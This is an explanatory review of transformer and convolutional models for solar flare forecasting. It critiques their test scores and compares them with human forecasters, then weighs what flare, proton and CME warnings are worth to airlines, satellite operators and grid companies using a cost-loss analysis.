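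In Leka and colleagues' 2022 tests, ultraviolet brightness helped to identify regions about to flare, which gives some reason to expect a benefit from ultraviolet images. But hot coronal gas can also be left over from earlier flares. If the ultraviolet channels mainly show that a region has flared recently, a list of recent flares would provide the same information with much less effort. Researchers could test this by giving a model the flare list and checking whether adding the images improves its forecasts.

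### One image or a sequence

In a 2026 experiment, Cao and Zhao tested whether a sequence of magnetograms forecasts flares better than a single one. They used magnetograms of active regions from January 2023 to September 2024, and their data included 442 C flares, 127 M flares and nine X flares. ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, turned each magnetogram into a list of 2,048 numbers. In one version, ResNet50 classified each image separately as coming before a C, M or X flare or no flare. In the other, a transformer received the lists for six consecutive hourly images.

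The sequence model did much better than the single-image model. Its F1 score, averaged over the four classes in proportion to their size, was 0.915, compared with 0.754. Cao and Zhao split the data by region into ten parts and tested on each in turn. The difference was statistically significant on all six measures.

The result is less impressive than it looks because all the quiet images came from regions that never produced a recorded flare. The model therefore never had to distinguish a flare-producing region's quiet days from the day before its flare, which is the hard part of forecasting. Its F1 score barely fell when the window grew to 72 hours (0.903), as one would expect if it had learned to distinguish active regions from inactive ones rather than detect an approaching flare.

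The weighted F1 score is also a poor measure of the model's skill. Quiet images outnumbered flare images by about 12 to 1 before the researchers added extra flare images, and with that mix, answering "no flare" every time would give an F1 score of about 0.89. Cao and Zhao also report balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the model got right, averaged across the classes. The model scored 0.880, while giving the same answer every time would score 0.25, so the model clearly can tell the classes apart.

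It's also unclear whether the gain came from change over time. Six images contain more information than one even if nothing changes, because errors in individual images average out. The sequence model also has an additional trained network. Cao and Zhao could check this by shuffling the six images or by replacing them with six copies of the latest one. If the score stayed the same, the model would not be using the order of the images.

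In the 2025 comparison of three transformers, using sequences of magnetograms did not improve the forecasts. The video model used 16 frames covering about 19 hours, and its TSS was slightly lower than the single-image model's. The TSS fell further, to 0.565, with sequences of about ten hours, and to 0.507 with sequences of more than three days. The long sequences also left far fewer training samples.

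The video model may have been at a disadvantage because it had been trained on far less everyday data than the image model. When the researchers retrained all of its layers instead of only a few, its TSS rose to 0.636, about the same as the image model's. They note that other studies usually found gains of only 0.02 to 0.03 from adding information about time, which is no more than the variation between repeated training runs.

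Deep SWM provides some evidence that a much longer image history improves forecasts. One part of the model processes four images taken an hour apart, and another processes 672 hours of images, or 28 days, slightly more than one rotation of the Sun. Removing the 28-day part lowered the TSS from 0.543 to 0.381. That part also contains features that the model learned in a separate round of training, so the missing history may not explain the whole drop.

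Alatoom and Nikolaou's model uses only the last few hours of data, and the evidence that sequences improve forecasts is weakest over such short periods. In ultraviolet tests, Leka and colleagues also found that trends over six hours were no more informative than the active region's latest state.

### Transformers against other networks

Results for attention are mixed even in tests against plain convolutional networks. *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* describes a full-disk network by Pandey and colleagues (2023) that did significantly better with attention than without, with a TSS of 0.54. It also reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found video transformers consistently outperformed convolutional networks.

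Yan and colleagues (2024) compared plain convolutional networks, several versions with attention, and a pretrained Vision Transformer. They found no statistically significant gain from attention modules across their measures. The best network had a TSS of 0.56 for M flares, with a spread of 0.10, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

The type of network seems to make little difference when forecasting from magnetic measurements. In 2019, Chen and colleagues achieved a TSS of 0.68 for M flares with a recurrent network and 20 measurements. In 2024, Donahue and Inceoglu achieved 0.66 with a pure transformer and 18 measurements. These were separate tests, so the comparison is only approximate.

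Roy and colleagues trained five convolutional networks as baselines for forecasting strong flares from SuryaBench, a collection of full-resolution SDO images. AlexNet, a 2012 network with only five convolutional layers, performed best.

AlexNet had the highest TSS, 0.359, followed by MobileNet with 0.326. Three versions of ResNet scored 0.320, 0.290 and 0.261, with deeper versions doing worse. The team suggests that the larger networks overfitted. None of the flare baselines was a transformer. It's unclear which flares these scores refer to, because the main text sets the threshold at M1.0 but the supplement gives 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre, where class X begins.

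In *Surya*, Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025) then tested a very large transformer on the same kind of forecast. NASA, IBM and several universities developed the model, also called Surya, which has 366 million weights. It uses eight ultraviolet channels and five maps of magnetic field and gas motion, all at the full 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. In pretraining, Surya learned to predict the next image, which requires no flare labels, so it could learn from far more images than an ordinary flare model.

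To adapt Surya to flares, the team froze its original weights and trained only small corrections to them. If W₀ is a table of frozen weights, the adapted table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two narrow tables of new weights, r is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. Fully retraining a table of 1,280 by 1,280 weights would adjust about 1.6 million numbers. If r = 8, B and A contain only 20,480 in total, which makes overfitting less likely.

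Surya had a TSS of 0.436, compared with 0.358 for AlexNet and 0.018 for ResNet50. The lead over AlexNet is moderate, and much of it could come from the extra training on unlabelled images rather than from the transformer. The ResNet50 score is strange because the same network had a TSS of 0.261 in SuryaBench, while AlexNet scored almost the same both times. ResNet50 may have trained badly the second time, so Surya's large lead over it is weak evidence that transformers forecast better.

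Surya's TSS probably understates its ability. Its Heidke skill score is 0.522 and its F1 score is 0.561. The three scores imply that it caught about 46 per cent of the flare cases and flagged about 2 per cent of the quiet ones, so it raised fewer alarms than there were flares. With a lower cut-off, it would have caught more flares and probably had a higher TSS, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

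The Surya team (Roy and colleagues) also tried using attention to combine features from different parts of the Sun into one forecast. They found that this added too many weights for such a rare event and "overfit heavily". Any flare model that relies on attention could have the same problem, especially if it is trained on SDOBenchmark, which is much smaller than the Surya team's dataset.

Deep SWM replaces attention in its forecasting network with state space models. A state space model keeps a running summary of its input and updates it at every step:

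xₖ = Axₖ₋₁ + Buₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + Duₖ

In these formulas, uₖ is the new input, xₖ is the summary and yₖ is the output. The learned table A controls how quickly old information fades. If A were the single number 0.9, an input would keep 35 per cent of its weight after ten hourly steps and almost none after two days. If A were 0.999, the input would still have about half its weight after 28 days. Attention over those 672 hours compares 451,584 pairs of time steps, whereas a state space model makes 672 updates.

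The developers tested the choice directly by replacing the state space models with attention, which lowered the TSS from 0.543 to 0.287. Using Mamba, another kind of state space model, gave 0.364. This is strong evidence against attention in this model, but the Brier skill scores are in the opposite order, at 0.753 with attention, 0.663 with Mamba and 0.334 for the chosen design. The attention version apparently gave better probabilities but worse yes-or-no answers. *Deep Space Weather Model* warns that a model can earn a high Brier skill score by favouring the common classes, but a different cut-off might also have closed part of the gap in TSS.

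Pretraining mattered about as much as architecture. Before learning to forecast, Deep SWM uses a transformer to learn to fill in hidden parts of solar images. The developers hid fewer patches in the most varied fifth of each image, which usually includes the sunspots. When they hid patches regardless of content, the TSS was only 0.40 to 0.43.

Some evidence supports combining convolution with attention, as the July 2026 model does. The dual-branch team found that its transformer did significantly worse when the team replaced the convolutional layers at the input with a simple linear step. This supports adding convolutions to a transformer, but it doesn't show that the transformer beats a good convolutional network.

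### The claim to beat human experts

Deep SWM's developers call its performance "superhuman", comparing it with daily forecasts by human experts in Japan from 2000 to 2015. The experts' forecasts had a TSS of 0.50 for M flares and above and a Brier skill score of 0.16, compared with 0.543 and 0.334 for Deep SWM.

The model's tests ran from December 2019 to November 2022, so the human forecasters and the model never forecast the same day. The early part of that period was close to solar minimum, when M flares were scarce, and there were no X flares in 2020. The lead in TSS is 0.043, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the model's own score between test periods, 0.074. American forecasters had a higher TSS than both the model and the other human forecasters, 0.58 from 1998 to 2024, but that score uses the best cut-off, chosen afterwards.

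In the last test period, Deep SWM caught 81 per cent of the cases with an M or X flare, but it also flagged 26 per cent of the others, and about 65 per cent of its alarms were false. It predicted an X flare 4,029 times, and one followed in 139 cases, or about 3 per cent. The developers made the model favour X flares because missing one can have serious consequences. Satellite operators would lose trust in a human forecaster who raised false alarms that often, so a fair test would have to compare the model with human forecasters at the same number of alarms as well as on the same dates.

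### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table lists the main scores for recent models. "C+" means class C and above, and likewise for M and M5.

| Model | Input | Target | Window | Data split | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarFlareNet | nine magnetic measurements | M+, one region | 24 hours from start of input | by region | 0.84 |
| EVEREST | nine magnetic measurements | C+, one region | 24 hours | by region | 0.97 |
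| EVEREST | nine magnetic measurements | M5+, one region | 24 hours | by region | 0.91 |
| Image transformer (2025) | one magnetogram | M+, one region | 24 hours | fixed split of an existing dataset | 0.65 |
| Video transformer (2025) | 16 magnetograms | M+, one region | 24 hours | fixed split of an existing dataset | 0.60 |
| X-ray transformer (2025) | one day of X-ray readings | M+, whole disk | 24 hours | average of five different splits | 0.74 |
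| AlexNet in SuryaBench | full-disk images | M+ (X in supplement), whole disk | 24 hours | by date | 0.36 |
| Surya | images in 13 channels | M+, whole disk | 24 hours | by date | 0.44 |
| Deep SWM | images in ten channels | M+, whole disk | 24 hours | by date | 0.54 |
| Dual-branch model | magnetogram and ten measurements | C+, one region | 24 hours | by region, natural mix | 0.42 |
| Dual-branch model | magnetogram and ten measurements | C+, one region | 24 hours | by region, balanced classes | 0.66 |
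| ResNet-Transformer | six magnetograms | C, M, X or no flare, one region | 24 hours | by region | none (F1 0.91) |

The scores in the last column are not directly comparable. EVEREST is at the top and the large image models are near the bottom, but the highest-scoring models forecast for single regions, while the lowest-scoring ones mostly forecast for the whole disk. A full-disk model has to avoid false alarms across all regions of the Sun at once. A regional test may also include hundreds of small, simple regions that almost any method can recognise as quiet, which lowers the false alarm rate.

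All three full-disk image models were also tested on dates outside their training period or in separate parts of the year, which is usually harder than a test on new regions from years covered in training. The models' cut-offs also differ. EVEREST's developers tuned the cut-off for each task using a mix of scores that included the TSS, whereas Surya's low number of alarms suggests that its cut-off was far from the best for the TSS.

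A model's score can depend heavily on the test. Deep Flare Net, the older network with 79 hand-picked features, had a TSS of 0.80 in its developers' own test, but *Deep Space Weather Model* lists it at 0.413 for 2014 and 2015. That difference is larger than the gap between Surya and the X-ray transformer.

Comparisons within one study, such as Deep SWM with and without attention, are more reliable because the samples stay the same. SuryaBench, FlareBench and SDOBenchmark are public, so researchers could test the newer models on one of them alongside persistence, a support vector machine and a forecast based on an X-ray record. For the July 2026 model, the most useful comparison would be with a plain convolutional network trained on the same SDOBenchmark samples and channels, using the same rule for choosing the cut-off.

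## What a flare forecast can warn of

The July 2026 press report described flares as a danger to satellites and city power supplies. A flare forecast can help protect them only if the flare causes the damage and operators would otherwise have too little warning. Both conditions depend on what leaves the Sun and how fast it travels.

### How long each hazard takes to reach Earth

Light from the Sun takes "just over eight minutes" to reach Earth, according to Starlust's *Massive solar flare bursts from the sun cause radio blackouts*. A flare's radiation takes effect as soon as the flare is visible, so only a forecast made beforehand can warn of a radio blackout.

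Energetic particles travel more slowly than light. A proton of 10 million electronvolts, the lowest energy that counts towards a radiation storm, moves at about 14 per cent of the speed of light and would take 57 minutes to reach Earth in a straight line. A proton of 100 million electronvolts moves at 43 per cent and would take 19 minutes. Protons actually take longer because they follow curved magnetic field lines. In an example from SpaceWeatherLive's *How do we know if a CME is Earth directed*, the proton count near Earth began to climb 32 minutes after the flare started.

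A coronal mass ejection (CME) reaches Earth one to three days after it leaves the Sun, according to *Earth-directed coronal mass ejection from the sun* (Fox, 2013). The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center gives 14 to 17 hours for the fastest CMEs and several days for the slowest. These times are consistent with CME speeds. At a constant 3,000 kilometres per second, a CME would arrive in 14 hours, and at 300 kilometres per second it would take nearly six days.

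| Hazard | Travel time | Possible warning once the flare is visible |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays and ultraviolet light | 8 minutes | none |
| Energetic protons | tens of minutes to hours | minutes to hours |
| Coronal mass ejection | usually one to three days | most of a day or more |

A flare forecast could extend the warning time for solar particles from minutes to hours, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the flare may occur at the start of the forecast window.

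Forecasters can warn of a CME without predicting the flare, because they can watch the cloud leave the Sun with a coronagraph, a telescope that blocks out the bright disk so that the faint gas around it becomes visible. A cloud heading for Earth looks like a full or partial ring around the Sun. According to SpaceWeatherLive, images from the SOHO spacecraft often take several hours to appear. That delay would use up much of the warning time for the fastest clouds.

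### Flares without an ejection

In February 2024, the Sun produced three X-class flares in about a day. All three disrupted shortwave radio, but the first two did not release a coronal mass ejection (CME), according to Anchorage Daily News' *The sun just launched 3 huge solar flares in 24 hours* (2024). At the time of the article, researchers did not yet know whether the third had. A perfect forecast of the first two flares would have helped radio operators, but power companies would have had no CME to prepare for.

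Solar physicists call a flare with a CME "eruptive" and one without "confined". *Predicting Associations between Solar Flares and Coronal Mass Ejections* (Li, Yurchyshyn and colleagues, 2026) presents a network meant to predict which kind a flare will be. It takes ten hourly magnetograms of an active region. A Vision Transformer turns each one into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network processes the ten lists in order. The researchers used flares from May 2010 to December 2022, left out regions more than 45 degrees from the centre of the disk, and put all the data from each region in either the training set or the test set. For comparison, they also ran the transformer alone on only the latest magnetogram.

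| Flares | Number | With a CME | TSS, hybrid network | TSS, transformer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 and above | 120 | 69 (58%) | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| M and above | 619 | 184 (30%) | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| C and above | 773 | 301 (39%) | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Seven in ten of the flares of class M and above had no CME. The stronger flares were more often eruptive, and only 23 per cent of the flares from M1 to M5 had a CME. The last row is misleading. It shows three quarters of the C flares as eruptive, but Li and colleagues explain that the NASA database they used records only a fraction of the weaker confined flares.

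Using a sequence raises the TSS by about 0.4, a surprisingly large gain for flare forecasting, where 0.02 to 0.03 is usual. The reason may be physical. In three regions that the network correctly classed as eruptive, the magnetic flux along the polarity inversion line fell over the ten hours, perhaps because opposite fields met and cancelled. Three confined cases showed no clear trend. But there are only six examples, and Li and colleagues point out that a field tilting towards the horizontal would look the same in their maps.

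It is also unclear how much of the evidence is independent. The M5 dataset has 4,330 images, but 120 flares with at most 24 hourly images before each should give no more than 2,880, so some images may count more than once. The test used a fifth of the data, which would be roughly 24 of these flares.

The network's forecast applies only if a flare occurs, so another model must predict the flare first, and the final forecast contains errors from both. In the earlier example of 1,000 regions, a flare model raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If 30 per cent of the flares are eruptive, the 135 alarms include 12 eruptive flares, 28 confined ones and 95 regions that will not flare. If the second network flags 80 per cent of the eruptive cases and 20 per cent of the rest, about 34 alarms remain, of which about ten are right. The 20 per cent figure is optimistic, since Li and colleagues did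 not train the network on quiet regions.

A model that forecasts flares from active regions would give no warning of a coronal mass ejection (CME) from a filament in a quiet part of the Sun.

### When an ejection will arrive

The Met Office starts its arrival forecasts once the cloud is visible. Gonzi, Bocquet and colleagues describe the method in *MOSWOC's Coronal Mass Ejection (CME) Ensemble Prediction System*. A forecaster fits a cone to coronagraph images, ideally from two well-separated spacecraft, to estimate the cloud's direction, width and speed. A computer model of the solar wind then simulates the cloud's movement outwards.

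Small errors in the fit grow as the cloud travels to Earth. A cloud moving at a constant 800 kilometres per second would arrive in 52 hours, but it would take 43 hours if it were 20 per cent faster and 65 if it were 20 per cent slower. The Met Office therefore runs the model 24 times with slightly different starting values, changing the speed by up to 20 per cent, the direction by up to 5 degrees and the width of the cone by up to 15 degrees.

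Gonzi and colleagues tested this system on 80 CMEs from 2016 to 2021. They counted a forecast as a hit if the median arrival time of the runs was within 24 hours of the real one. The system had hits for 37 of the 62 CMEs that reached Earth, or 60 per cent. It also predicted an arrival for 14 of the 18 that never reached Earth.

The team then tried 81 runs instead of 24, using a low, middle and high value for each of four quantities (3⁴ = 81). This gave 36 hits and 16 false alarms, so the extra runs did not help. Gonzi and colleagues still prefer the new version because its mathematical basis is sounder.

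The Met Office researchers later published the work in the journal *Space Weather*. 24 Канал's *Чому передбачити сонячний викид складніше, ніж ураган на Землі* (2026) ("Why predicting a solar ejection is harder than predicting a hurricane on Earth") reports that about 40 per cent of forecasts fell within a one-day window. That is lower than the 60 per cent above, possibly because the window was one day in total rather than a day on either side.

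According to the same article, in many cases more than 80 per cent of the runs agreed on an arrival time, but the cloud arrived a day earlier or later. All the runs can share the same error, so agreement between them doesn't justify the confidence it usually does in a hurricane forecast. The researchers blame faulty maps of the Sun's magnetic field and the near absence of solar wind measurements close to the Sun.

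Other groups have also struggled to forecast arrival times. Palmerio, Riley and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of forecasts from many teams that put the uncertainty at about 15 hours. If the errors followed a bell curve of that width, almost 90 per cent would be under 24 hours, so the Met Office's 60 per cent looks poor. Its test may have included harder cases, and a cloud wrongly predicted to miss Earth would also count as an error.

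Even a correct forecast of when a coronal mass ejection will reach Earth doesn't include the direction of its magnetic field, which largely determines how strong the geomagnetic storm will be. A flare forecast is made even earlier, before anyone knows whether there will be an ejection.

### Spotting a region before it appears

In August 2026, the New Jersey Institute of Technology announced EarlyDetect, a transformer designed to detect active regions before they reach the Sun's surface. Sound waves constantly travel through the Sun, and a rising magnetic field weakens them slightly. EarlyDetect detected these signs an average of 9.24 hours before regions became visible.

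*Forecasting Continuum Intensity for Solar Active Region Emergence Prediction using Transformers* (Tirona, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version in detail. The model takes 110 hours of SDO readings of the surface magnetic field and the strength of sound waves in four frequency bands, and predicts how bright each patch of the surface will be over the next 12 hours. Emergence begins when a patch darkens steadily for at least four hours, as it does when sunspots form.

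In that version, the average lead was 4.73 hours, about half the later figure. The 4.73-hour average came from only five test regions, and the model was late for two of them. The standard deviation was 14.6 hours, so the average has a standard error of about 6.5 hours and could easily be due to chance.

The averages also hide large errors, because early and late alarms cancel out. In region 11698, the model was 9.75 hours early on average, but its alarms for the four patches came 70 hours early, 41 hours early, 11 hours late and 61 hours late.

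The measure itself also has a problem. Tirona and colleagues subtract the observed start of the darkening from the predicted start, so a perfectly timed prediction scores zero. An early prediction may work as an alarm, but it is also a timing error, and the training favours such errors because it penalises only late predictions. A better test would count how often the model raises an alarm over parts of the Sun where nothing emerges. The model was trained on known emergence events, and NJIT acknowledges that it still produces occasional false alarms.

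Adding a convolutional step moved the average prediction from 4.73 hours early to 7.20 hours late, although the team had expected it to help. The convolutions apparently smoothed away the faint early signal. They ran along the time series, so the result has little bearing on the layers that Alatoom and Nikolaou use to find patterns within an image.

On the day the EarlyDetect study came out, NASA (2026) announced a model from its COFFIES research centre (Consequences Of Fields and Flows in the Interior and Exterior of the Sun), saying it could predict active regions up to 12 hours ahead. This is evidently the same work. COFFIES helped to fund EarlyDetect, and Starlust's *NASA's AI can spot storm-making regions on the Sun* mentions the same journal, type of transformer and NJIT physicist, Alexander Kosovichev. The model predicts 12 hours ahead, but its average result is 9.24 hours.

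Starlust suggests the method could be especially useful for the far side of the Sun, but this would need different observations because SDO images only the near side.

An emergence alarm from EarlyDetect gives forecasters a place to watch before Alatoom and Nikolaou's model has a region to examine, but it doesn't estimate whether the region will flare, let alone within 24 hours. A new region takes one to several days to develop fully, and many never produce a major eruption. In *Prediction of Magnetic Flux Evolution During Solar Active Region Emergence* (Dogan, Kasapis and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers use a recurrent network to forecast how a region's magnetic flux changes as it emerges. This is closer to what a flare forecaster needs, because large regions with a lot of flux tend to flare more.

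### The radiation storm of November 2025

On 11 November 2025, the Sun produced an X5 flare, the strongest of the year. It peaked at about 10:00 Universal Time, when Europe and Africa were in daylight, and caused radio blackouts on both continents, as GPS Daily's *2025's strongest solar flare triggers global radio blackout* (2025) reports. The region of the Sun that produced the flare also ejected a fast coronal mass ejection (CME).

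Some of the protons had enough energy to set off showers of particles that instruments on the ground could detect, in the largest event of this kind for almost 20 years. British and Dutch researchers launched weather balloons within an hour and collected readings from commercial aircraft. *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost* (Lee, 2026) reports their finding that one flight from London to New York received 42.6 per cent more radiation than normal.

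That is a large percentage rise, but it gave a passenger less than half the dose of an extra crossing. Balloons from Lerwick in Scotland recorded radiation at the "moderate" advisory level only above the height at which airliners fly, and at the "severe" level at heights associated with supersonic aircraft. These readings came several hours after the peak, so earlier levels may have been higher.

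The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that issues radiation advisories for aviation, did not issue one. That may have been the right decision for ordinary airliners, but the balloon data came too late to determine whether it was.

A flare forecast would have been of limited use here. Forecasters could have given a high chance of a strong flare, since the region had produced several in the days before, but very few X flares lead to a particle event this large. An airline that changed its flights for every X-flare alarm would have done so hundreds of times for each event like this one. Particles can arrive within half an hour of the flare, when an aircraft may already be over the Atlantic. Fast measurement of the radiation and a quick advisory would have helped more than a better flare forecast.

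The event was also confused with Airbus's recall of about 6,000 A320-family jets for a software fix. The recall followed a fault on 30 October that changed one aircraft's altitude. Early reports blamed solar radiation, but there was no solar storm that day. Lee attributes the fault to a stray cosmic ray, which no flare forecast could have predicted.

### What operators can do with a warning

*Deep Space Weather Model* lists rerouting flights, preparing satellites for safe mode, and strengthening power grids as responses to a flare forecast. These responses address different hazards and need different warnings.

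For airlines, the immediate risk from a flare is losing long-distance radio. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center describes the lowest level of radio blackout, which starts at M1, as an occasional loss of contact and a brief weakening of low-frequency navigation signals. Few airlines would reroute a flight for that, but a crew could arrange a backup satellite link at little cost. Rerouting makes more sense for a strong radiation storm, when flights near the poles face both radio trouble and a higher radiation dose. Flying lower also reduces the dose but burns more fuel.

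An M-class threshold is too low for many users. A forecast that gives separate probabilities for M1, M5 and X1 would let an airline prepare a backup at one level and change a route at another.

In safe mode, a satellite shuts down non-essential systems and waits for instructions. This protects its electronics from particles but interrupts service to customers. A satellite company could respond to a flare forecast with less disruptive steps, such as putting more staff on duty or postponing a delicate manoeuvre, and reserve safe mode for when the proton count starts to rise.

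Grid companies need forecasts of geomagnetic storms. With a day's notice, they can postpone maintenance so that more lines are available to share the load. They usually have that much time after a CME leaves the Sun, and they can use coronagraph images to rule out most flares as a threat. A flare forecast could at most prompt them to check those images more often.

### When a warning is worth acting on

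The cost-loss rule turns a probability into a decision. Suppose a protective measure costs C and prevents a loss L, and the chance of the damaging event is p. Acting always costs C. Doing nothing costs pL on average, so acting pays if

pL > C, or p > C/L

If the measure costs 1 and the loss is 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If the measure prevents only half the loss, the saving is 10 and the threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

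The rule explains why a forecast with many false alarms can still be valuable. In Camporeale and Berger's test of the American forecasts, only 7 per cent of the X-flare alarms were right at a cut-off of 5 per cent. If acting on an alarm costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 when the alarm is right, each alarm would still have prevented an average loss of 0.07 × 20 = 1.4.

The table applies the rule to the 9,828 days in that test, 254 of which had an X flare. It assumes that every X flare causes the loss unless the operator has acted. The published hit rate and TSS imply about 3,300 American alarms.

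| Policy | Days with protection | X-flare days without it | Total cost if L = 20 | Total cost if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 254 | 5,080 | 2,540 |
| Always act | 9,828 | 0 | 9,828 | 9,828 |
| Act on American alarms, 5% cut-off | 3,300 | 18 | 3,660 | 3,480 |
| Act the day after an X flare | 254 | 201 | 4,274 | 2,264 |
| Perfect forecast | 254 | 0 | 254 | 254 |

For a user with a loss of 20, the American alarms are the best real option and save 28 per cent compared with never acting. They cost more than never acting for a user with a loss of 10, who does best with the simple persistence rule. No single skill score could therefore rank the two forecasts correctly for both users.

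A yes-or-no forecast has a built-in probability cut-off, so it suits only users whose costs match that cut-off. The cut-off with the highest TSS equals the flare rate, which is unrelated to any user's costs. For their model to help several industries, Alatoom and Nikolaou will need to publish its probabilities, and these will have to be well calibrated. A satellite company that acts when the chance of a flare exceeds 5 per cent would waste money if the model forecast 8 per cent when the true chance was 3 per cent.

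Edward-Inatimi, Owens and colleagues (2026) tested this for the ordinary solar wind in *Calibrating Probabilistic Solar-Wind Forecasts Driven by the Wang-Sheeley-Arge Model*. They calibrated a set of model runs and found, using a cost-loss analysis, that the calibrated forecasts had value for users, although calibration made the forecasts less decisive. They also found that current methods don't capture well how variable the solar wind is near solar maximum, when users most need forecasts.

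The probability in the rule must be that of the event that causes the loss, which for a grid company is a strong geomagnetic storm. Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance of a flare of class M or above. If 30 per cent of such flares have a CME, the chance of a CME is 12 per cent. If one in five of those CMEs hits Earth with its magnetic field pointing south for long enough, the chance of a strong storm is 2.4 per cent. A company with a threshold of 5 per cent should therefore not act on the flare forecast. Once a coronagraph shows a fast CME heading for Earth, the flare and the CME are no longer in doubt, and the chance of a strong storm rises to 20 per cent or more.

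### Where the trillion-dollar estimate comes from

*Deep Space Weather Model* puts the potential damage from "a major solar flare" at 0.6 to 2.6 trillion US dollars. The figure comes from *Solar storm risk to the North American electric grid*, a 2013 report by Trevor Maynard, Neil Smith and Sandra Gonzalez for the insurance market Lloyd's. It covers long power cuts in North America after an extreme geomagnetic storm on the scale of the 1859 Carrington event. A coronal mass ejection would cause that damage, not the radiation from a flare.

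The mistake matters if someone puts the figure into the cost-loss rule, because they would be combining the probability of a common event with the cost of an extremely rare one. With a loss of 600 billion dollars, a measure costing 60 million would be worth taking at any probability above 0.01 per cent, so a grid company would have to act on almost every flare alarm. Yet none of the M flares between 1998 and 2024 led to a storm of that size.

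An earlier warning would help a grid company most in an extreme storm. The fastest coronal mass ejections (CMEs) take only 14 to 18 hours to reach Earth, and waiting for late coronagraph images could use up several of those hours. To help, a forecast made before the eruption would have to identify the rare regions that can produce such a CME, which is much harder than predicting an M flare.
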